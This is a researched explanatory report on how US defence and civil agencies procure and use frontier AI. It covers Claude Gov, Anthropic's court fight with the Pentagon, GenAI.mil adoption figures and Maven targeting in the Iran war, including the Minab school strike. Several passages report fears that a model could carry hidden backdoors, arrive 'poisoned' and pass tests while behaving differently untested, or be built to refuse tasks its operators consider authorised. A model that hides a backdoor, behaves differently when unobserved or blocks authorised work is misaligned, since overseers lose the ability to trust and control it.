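# Military and government use of frontier AI, and the relationships between AI developers and defence agencies

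## What is frontier AI, and how does it reach a military network?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The main US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, first sold them to businesses and the public. Since 2024 they have also supplied armed forces, intelligence services and civil agencies. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that national security customers use Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

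The public knows most about the United States, where the government has released contracts and a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) reached the courts in 2026. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court papers use that name.

### Models, agents and refusals

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train on large datasets and customers can put to many uses. The frontier models that matter most to armed forces are large language models. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, and then adjusting them further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The finished model is essentially a very large file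 of weights. Anyone with the file and enough specialised computers can run it without a connection to the developer, and military use depends heavily on this. Nobody chose the weights one by one, and engineers can only partly explain why a given set of them produces a given answer, so these models are often called black boxes.

A model works as an agent, rather than just answering as a chatbot does, when software gives it tools, such as a search function, a database connection or the ability to run code, and lets it choose the next step. The user sets a goal, the model requests an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the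 Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin wrote that a language model can produce output that departs from its trainers' goals or reflects mistaken judgments in its training data, and that the risk grows when the model acts in the world with little human supervision.

Developers have three layers of protection against this and against misuse by customers. The first is training, which makes a model decline some requests. The second is monitoring, in which separate software checks the model's inputs and outputs and may flag or block them. Either training or monitoring can produce a refusal. The third is the usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do and binds them through the contract.

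In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the service to the agency's work. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected Anthropic of malice or even negligence, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix. This small episode shows why a government customer might want its own version. Safeguards that suit the general public can obstruct specialists who work on the subjects those safeguards restrict.

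### Who buys, and by what route

The Pentagon is the main military buyer. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the adoption of AI and can sign its own agreements. In July 2025 it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the same announcement, CDAO (2025) listed other ways its users could already reach commercial models. Staff at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, had an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. Other users reached the models through the Pentagon's data platforms, including Advana, an analytics system, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. A soldier or analyst may therefore use a frontier model without opening the developer's own product.

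Intelligence agencies are customers too, and several of them are part of the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central purchasing office for civilian government. In August 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply Claude to the executive, legislative and judicial branches.

A developer can deal with any of these buyers directly, but it often works through a prime contractor or cloud provider that holds the government contract and brings the developer in under it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* separately discusses seeking a prime contract to sell AI systems to the Pentagon and seeking a subcontract from the company that wins one. According to an earlier ruling quoted in a forum post, *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir.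 When a developer works through a prime contractor, the Pentagon has terms with the contractor and the contractor has terms with the developer, so the developer's usage policy reaches the military only through the contractor.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs ordinary federal contracts, with rules on competition, accounting, audits and disputes. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the company's other lawsuit, lists the government's options under those rules for ending or changing a contract: an agency can end it for its own convenience, end it for cause after a breach, order changes within its scope, or negotiate with the prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. A developer working as a subcontractor can therefore lose military work without ever having had a contract with the military.

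The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which is something other than a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress allows these for research and prototypes. Most of the acquisition regulation does not apply to them, so the parties can negotiate terms that an ordinary contract would largely fix in advance, such as rights in data and software or the grounds for ending the agreement. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production deal without holding another competition. These agreements are usually quicker, and they suit technology companies that have never set up their accounting for federal audits. Because their terms vary, the standard rules are a poor guide to what the two sides agreed, and finding out requires reading the agreement itself. The Pentagon used this form for its 2025 prototype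 agreement with OpenAI.

### The path of Claude Gov

Claude Gov is Anthropic's family of models for national security customers, and the Pentagon began using it in March 2025 through partner platforms. Anthropic trained it to handle classified material that commercial Claude may refuse. Its usage policy is also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over these two restrictions in February 2026.

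Such a model needs several approvals before it can be used, including one for the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets Pentagon contractors, spent 18 months examining Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A facility clearance is granted to an organisation, based on who owns and runs it and whether it can be trusted to protect secrets. It allows the company to support classified projects.

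The computers that run a model need their own approval. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government-wide scheme for approving cloud services, and at Impact Levels 4 and 5 on the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, while classified networks operate at levels 6 and 7. The June approvals were therefore the highest available for unclassified data, but did not by themselves allow Claude onto a classified network. A contractor's existing system can provide that access. When Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services in November 2024, it planned to run Claude in its own environment, which was already accredited at level 6.

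According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model for security and evaluate its behaviour before they approve it for operations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.

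Once in operation, the model is fixed. It does not learn from its users and cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, and it has no means to access, alter or shut down the deployed copy. Nor can it send out a small correction, as a software company would. To change Claude's behaviour at this level, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one entirely and passes through the same testing. (The surroundings are another matter. A contractor can connect a fixed model to new data or new tools, and what the whole system does will change accordingly.)

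These findings rest mainly on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. They are still among the firmer facts on this subject, because the government had strong reason to dispute his account of access and offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers relied on the same declaration when they described the testing, and in a separate filing they wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The findings cover only one developer's models under the arrangements of that time, and another developer may have agreed to different terms.

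### When the developer runs the servers

Most customers of frontier models instead send prompts to computers that the developer operates and receive the answers over the network. The developer can then keep records, run filters on each exchange, withhold an answer, substitute a newer model or suspend an account. Commercial Claude has safeguards of this type, which detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Of these safeguards, Claude Gov retains only a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or affect the model.

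Where a third party such as a cloud company runs the servers, much of this power passes to that company, and how much the developer keeps depends on their agreement. A developer that wants to enforce its usage policy would therefore rather keep the model on its own servers, but a commander has to consider that the supplier of a hosted model could interrupt it during an operation, whether on purpose or by accident. Other software carries a similar risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a commentary for federal contractors, gives the examples of online software providers, which can cut off customers for not paying, and application developers that can push updates.

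### Limits and dependence after handover

Once a developer hands over a model, most of its usage policy depends on another party's promise to follow it. Judge Lin called the policy for Pentagon work a purely contractual limit, one that Anthropic can neither enforce by technical means nor directly monitor. If a military user broke the terms, the company would probably learn of it from the customer, the contractor or the press. It would then have the same remedies as any other supplier, including refusing to provide the next model.

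Training is the exception, because whatever Anthropic has trained into the weights goes with the file. A model that declines a type of request in the laboratory may well decline it on a classified network without any action by the company. This was the central issue in the second lawsuit. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic by two votes to one. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the military considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but under the statute the effect on the product was enough.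 The dissenting judge would have required deception or subversion, as National Law Review explains. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

The Pentagon cannot look inside the models it has bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that the military would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also argued at first that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later replaced that argument with a narrower one, that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". The narrower argument is better because tests sample a model's behaviour only on the prompts that testers think of, so a model could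 pass them and still behave differently in situations nobody tried. Since a fixed model can only be replaced, the military must also go back to a developer for every improvement, and each new version might be poisoned.

Judge Lin answered that nothing in the government's record explained why the Pentagon's testing would miss such tampering, or why anyone should expect Anthropic to attempt it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. That concession badly weakened the case for singling out Anthropic, but it also means the Pentagon faces this risk whichever developer it buys from.

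## How far have the US military and civil agencies taken up frontier AI?

By late 2026 most of the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel had used a frontier model at work, mainly for documents and other office tasks on unclassified networks. Smaller groups used the models for logistics, cyber work and intelligence analysis, partly on classified networks. The AI in weapons seems to be mostly of other kinds, such as software that recognises vehicles in video, and much of it is still in development. Official figures track adoption almost month by month, but they contain little information about how often people use the models or whether their work has improved.

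### First steps, 2024 and 2025

Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, was among the early users. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its staff had to attend and summarise far more meetings. According to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*, they first tried to generate summaries from audio recordings, but this failed because each recipient cared about different things. In early 2024 the command began running a large language model on SIPR, a classified network with no access to the open internet. The model was useful for writing code, where programmers quickly notice mistakes, and for helping staff judge which documents they could disclose. It was better at finding the right passage in a long document than at summarising the document. Few later accounts of military use are as informative, because few officials describe what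 did not work.

Claude reached defence and intelligence agencies that November through Palantir, and for a time it had no competitor on classified systems. Emil Michael later told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any single developer may fall behind. The CDAO's July 2025 awards widened the choice on paper, but the $200 million attached to each was a ceiling and doesn't show how much the Pentagon actually spent.

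The Pentagon took a much larger step on 9 December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff use commercial AI models. A pop-up message appeared on workers' screens. Fortune (2026), citing the trade outlet DefenseScoop, describes a hasty launch that some staff knew nothing about. According to an official account from Joint Base San Antonio, some people doubted that the tool was legitimate until posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reassured them. At first the portal offered only Google's Gemini for Government, which staff could use with data up to the level of controlled unclassified information.

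### The orders of January 2026

A month later the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum in which Hegseth ordered the whole organisation to become "AI-first". He named seven "pace-setting projects". Two concern office work: GenAI.mil itself, and a programme to build agents for administrative tasks. The other five are for fighting and intelligence:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
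- Agent Network develops agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence.

Each project had a single leader, who had to report progress every month and arrange a first demonstration by users within six months.

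Each military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. They also had to hand over catalogues of their data. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can now waive any requirement not set by statute, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also ordered a standard "any lawful use" clause for AI contracts.

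Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, so "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.) This is a serious argument if rivals are adopting the technology quickly, because moving slowly is then dangerous too. However, the memorandum does not estimate either risk, and the balance surely differs between a tool that fills in travel forms and one that helps to choose targets.

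One order requires the Pentagon's CDAO to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. On classified networks, each new version must also be tested within those 30 days.

Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure usage and "mission impact", and to decide mainly on that basis which efforts to fund or drop. This affects how to read what the Pentagon publishes about adoption, because usage is far easier to count than impact, and managers who want to keep their budgets have a reason to raise usage whether or not the tool helps. One official described to Vincent an "edict" under which staff may not bring in work that they have not run through AI at least once. The aim of making people learn a new skill was sensible, but the rule also generates usage that is no evidence of better work.

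### Classified networks and a choice of models

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their systems on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Oracle joined the list later. Only some of these companies are frontier developers. SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok, while Microsoft and Amazon matter here largely as cloud providers and Nvidia as a chipmaker. Noury reported for Military Times that the Pentagon wants the systems to combine data, improve commanders' understanding of events and support their decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms, and the announcement does not show how much the military would use the systems or spend on them.

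Anthropic was missing because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March. The replacement of Claude is indirect evidence that the classified use was real, since moving the work to other models took half a year. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that everything on the Maven Smart System had moved months before. He did not say what the 90% was a share of, and as a party to the dispute he had an incentive to describe the move as easy.

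ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had clearance for Impact Level 5. The military edition of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon expects staff to use it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials had named Claude, ChatGPT and Grok as coming additions in December 2025, and the Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI in February, more than six months before ChatGPT reached the portal. Hegseth's 30-day target applies to new versions of models, and installing a product for the first time is harder, but the delay suggests that ordinary practice was far from the target.

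### What do the user figures measure?

The early figures for GenAI.mil count everyone who had ever used the portal. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that it passed one million "unique users" in two months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official gave a figure of 1.2 million "discrete users" in April. These counts include anyone who tried the tool once in December and never came back, so they cannot fall.

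Reports sometimes changed what a user figure measured. In June Michael said that 1.5 million personnel were using the portal (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Three days later *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) presented the same number as daily users. That is almost certainly wrong. The Department of War (2026), in a notice about a change that took effect on 26 June, said that just over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil, so 1.5 million daily users would mean that nearly all of them logged in every day.

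The same notice reports "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Across 1.6 million users, 20 million prompts would be about 12 each, and 90 million would be fewer than 60 each, which a keen chatbot user can send in a few days. Many of the users had joined late and had little time to send more, but the average still suggests that most people used the tool only occasionally.

By September officials had switched to a better measure, the number of weekly users. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher figure for a single week. Either figure means that around two thirds of the workforce used the portal in a week. Both are well above the total of almost 1.7 million that Kelley (2026)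 reported at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The portal must have gained at least 300,000 new users over the summer, and probably many more, because some earlier users will have stopped using it. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may explain part of the increase, as could a change in the method of counting. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure that is about a quarter of the weekly total and probably closer to the number of people whose work depends on the tool.

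Stanley compared these numbers with the "maybe 80,000" people who used AI across the department before the launch. That baseline is a rough estimate, but even if the true figure were much higher, access would still have increased greatly within a year.

### Civil agencies

Civilian agencies have also expanded their use of AI, with less publicity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. These are inventory entries that cover every type of AI and can range from a small pilot to a service on which a whole agency relies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a later review of purchasing, reported that federal use more than doubled between those two years. Both comparisons end before the GSA made frontier models cheap.

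In August 2025, the General Services Administration agreed nominal introductory prices with several developers, such as $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT. It also opened USAi, a shared service where agencies can try models from different developers. Signing up at these prices costs an agency almost nothing, so the number of agencies that did is weak evidence of how much they value the models.

The discounts are now running out. Sterling Thomas, the GAO's chief scientist, said in November 2026 that he expected a significant slowdown in federal use over the next eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, and agents that work through many steps process a lot of text. Thomas suggested that agencies could save money by stopping agents that have gone off task, or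 by running openly available models on their own computers. The tools agencies keep at full price will be better evidence of value than the uptake so far, because agencies will have to give up something else to pay for them.

### Office work, logistics and cyber operations

Office work is the only kind of use that is clearly routine across the military. Staff use GenAI.mil to draft and summarise documents, complete forms and search policy. The Army has also built a chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the chatbot and a tool for the White House's World Cup task force that cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The use of AI to speed up defence contracting was still being piloted in September.

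The government's tools are weaker than the ones people can buy for themselves. An official told Vincent in September that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil did not let other software call its models, did not work inside their inbox, and did not let them build agents. The last complaint seems to conflict with the Pentagon's count of "hundreds of thousands" of agents on the same portal. Perhaps most of those are saved instructions for a chatbot, which an ordinary user can create in minutes, while the official meant software that acts across several systems.

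The best account of AI use in logistics concerns Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the rest of the military. During the 2026 war with Iran, data scientists working on its operations floor built about 33 applications in two weeks, producing a first version of each within 24 hours. One picked out State Department cables that might affect flights or access to bases. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. About half of the 33 remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which retells a DefenseScoop interview with the command's chief data officer, found no second source for these numbers. The share still in use is nevertheless more informative than most adoption figures, because it counts what people kept after trying it. By that measure,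 logistics is somewhere between trial and routine use.

Combining data in this way creates a security risk. At the conference covered by MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the technology supplier Broadcom described how a model with maintenance, supply and deployment records could work out which units are about to run into trouble. That assessment isn't in any of the records, and it may be far more sensitive than they are.

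Anthropic named cyber operations among the national security uses of Claude in February 2026. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His team was training people to take such tools to other units, so the Army hopes to repeat what is so far a local success. Hetrick's figures, like those from Transportation Command, come from the people who made the tools and measure only time. A full evaluation would also count errors, including any that a human would have caught in the slower workflow.

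### Language models and other military AI

In intelligence and targeting, it matters which type of AI an official means. The military has used machine learning on images for years. Developers train an image-recognition system on labelled pictures until it can mark, say, the vehicles in a new one. Such a system does a single job, testers can score it against pictures with known contents, and a small version fits on a drone. A language model works with text, handles almost any subject and is much harder to score because its answers have no fixed form.

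Maven began in 2017 as a project of the older type, to detect and identify objects in imagery and video, and that use is now routine. Language models were added later to search reports and answer questions about the collected data, and are now available to Maven users on classified networks. Anthropic also listed intelligence analysis among Claude's established uses. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, but its figures do not separate the two types, and an unknown share of these uses involves no frontier model.

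Anthropic's list also included operational planning, so AI has been used for this since early 2026 at the latest, although few details are public. Planning by networks of AI agents is at an earlier stage. Hegseth's Agent Network project is developing it for large headquarters, and the Marine Corps is testing a version for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with their commanders.

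### The GAO's review of ten projects

The count of 378 comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the most detailed independent review of how the Pentagon develops AI. The auditors chose ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary in the Russian newspaper AiF, describes several of these projects. Intelligence agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video. The Space Force is introducing it to track objects in orbit and tell disguised weapons from debris, and the Navy is introducing it to recognise targets from uncrewed vessels. The Army plans to equip its future XM30 fighting vehicle with sensors that would spot and follow enemy drones. Cyber Command is working with Johns Hopkins University on a set of agents that brings together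 data from many sources and makes it accessible through a language model. Of these projects, only Cyber Command's clearly depends on a language model. The Marine Corps agents, which the review also covers, probably do too.

The auditors examined management and safeguards, and did not measure whether the projects work. Their yardstick was the Pentagon's own guidance on "Responsible AI", a set of six tenets from 2021 on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

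| Question about the project | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four answered that none did |
| Will anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

Some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memorandum and lack the force of a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO cautions that ten projects are too few to represent all 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and Hegseth issued his orders, so it describes the department when it was adopting AI more slowly.

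Staffing is a more lasting problem. The CDAO division that helps others apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to settle shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four components thought collaboration could have helped them during that time. The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

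The report also describes the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which differed from Hegseth's view of speed by treating safeguards as a way to adopt AI faster, on the theory that people hesitate to use tools they do not trust. The growth of GenAI.mil shows that staff will use a chatbot for paperwork without much persuasion. It is poor evidence of how readily soldiers would accept AI in weapons, where mistakes do far more harm and soldiers have better reasons to hesitate.

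### Autonomous systems and a command to run them

The autonomous systems that could use frontier AI are mostly on trial or planned. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, software that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together without step-by-step human control, and Swarm Forge is looking for further ideas. Much of the appeal of autonomous systems is financial. Good Morning America gives the example of a drone that steers by comparing images of the ground, which is probably less reliable than a Tomahawk missile but avoids guidance technology that helps push the price of each Tomahawk into the millions. Image recognition can do this steering without a language model.

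In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memorandum published on 3 December sets out the timetable, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon wants to choose a four-star commander for the president to nominate by early January, and to establish the command by October 2027. It also plans to ask Congress in December for powers to buy equipment and to act in some respects like a separate armed service. Without those powers the command would presumably have to rely on the existing services to buy its drones. Support for the command in the annual defence policy bill looks doubtful, as the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled.

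## What is known about the models' use in combat, and are they reliable enough?

When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Claude was part of the Pentagon's main targeting software. Press reports also link it to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Its contribution to any particular strike is not public. The Pentagon has published no error rates for frontier models in this work, so outsiders must judge reliability from accidents, experiments and the accounts of unnamed officials. That evidence supports using the models to search, translate and summarise where people check the results, but gives little reason to trust targets or intelligence reports they produce without an independent check.

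### From sensor data to a strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System covers most of the steps between collecting intelligence and attacking a target:

1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. A language model can translate the intercepts and summarise written reports.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be military, such as vehicles. A language model adds little here.
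3. Maven connects each object or place with what intelligence databases hold about it, including its classification, for example as a naval facility. A language model lets an analyst ask in ordinary words what is known about a site.
4. The software ranks the possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles a strike package. Claude reportedly helped with the ranking and drafted a legal justification for each strike.
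5. People review the package. A senior officer must approve a target before it goes on a strike list, and commanders decide whether and when to attack.
6. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

The account of Claude's part in ranking and legal drafting comes from Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), and no official document confirms it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons, but this does not establish how much of that work Claude did. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude as an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven but does not explain what the layer did.

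Claude's presence in the system is much better established, because Emil Michael confirmed it when he described moving Maven's work to other models. In April the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that in 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

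If Claude did draft legal justifications, the wording of the request matters. A model asked to justify a strike will usually produce a fluent argument for it, whatever the quality of the intelligence. A lawyer who starts from that draft may find it harder to notice what is missing than one who starts by asking whether the strike is lawful.

Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data. This figure measures image recognition, not Claude's performance. It also combines two kinds of mistake, overlooking a real target and marking something harmless as a target, and only the second directly endangers civilians. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

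### The capture of Maduro

On 13 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Maduro on 3 January, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* but could not verify it. Anthropic would not comment on whether any specific operation had involved Claude, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

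The court record lends some support to the Journal's report but does not prove it. In its September ruling, the appeals court described an Anthropic executive raising concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", an exchange that later contributed to the company's break with the Pentagon. Martinez (2026) notes in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* that the judges did not name the operation and that Anthropic put press reports about the Maduro mission into the record.

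Nobody has disclosed what Claude did. Court documents list its general uses on classified systems as processing documents, summarising threat assessments and translating intercepts. Any of these could have helped to plan a raid. Suggestions that it tracked people or vehicles are guesses.

The reported use of Claude in the raid need not have broken Anthropic's rules, because the Pentagon's partners had accepted a looser version of the usage policy. Early coverage implied a breach because the policy for ordinary customers forbids violence, weapons development and surveillance. A source told Fox News (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, 2026) that Anthropic could see classified usage and was confident that it complied. The court evidence contradicts the claim that Anthropic could see this usage, so if the company was confident, it was probably relying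 on what its partners told it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, according to a Washington Post report that Military Times cites. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans still made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

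A day has 86,400 seconds. If a single team had reviewed 1,000 targets one after another without a break, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several teams working in parallel would have had proportionately longer:

| Teams reviewing at the same time | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These times are only illustrative, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war, when they had no such deadline. Still, careful review at this pace takes a lot of people. If every target needed three reviewers for an hour and 12 minutes, 150 reviewers would have had to be on duty around the clock.

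Speed did not decide the war. By July, according to sources quoted by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that Central Command had mostly exhausted its list of targets, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. His criticism is mainly of the strategy, so better targeting software would not have addressed it.

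### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ; Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base.

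The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so almost everything known about the causes comes from unnamed officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. When the war began, the main targeting database still listed the school as a military facility. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

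CNN's sources also said that the targeting databases displayed warnings that intelligence on some sites was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes anyway. According to two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

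Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they mentioned two other causes: President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

Palantir says that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Its answer is reasonable about the data, because the government maintains the database, but less reassuring about how the military used the software. If officers believed that Maven was checking the age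 of the intelligence, somebody should have told them that it was not.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military officials who said that people, not AI, were at fault. This does not rule out that those people relied too heavily on AI. Nothing published shows that a model misread an image of the school or picked the site by itself. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, but software that relied on the database would have done so even if it was working correctly.

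The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile. If the databases already displayed warnings, staff did not need Maven to discover that the intelligence was old. The warnings may have reached the commanders but not the people who worked in Maven, or there may have been so many that people stopped reading them. These two explanations call for different remedies, which is one reason the unreleased findings matter.

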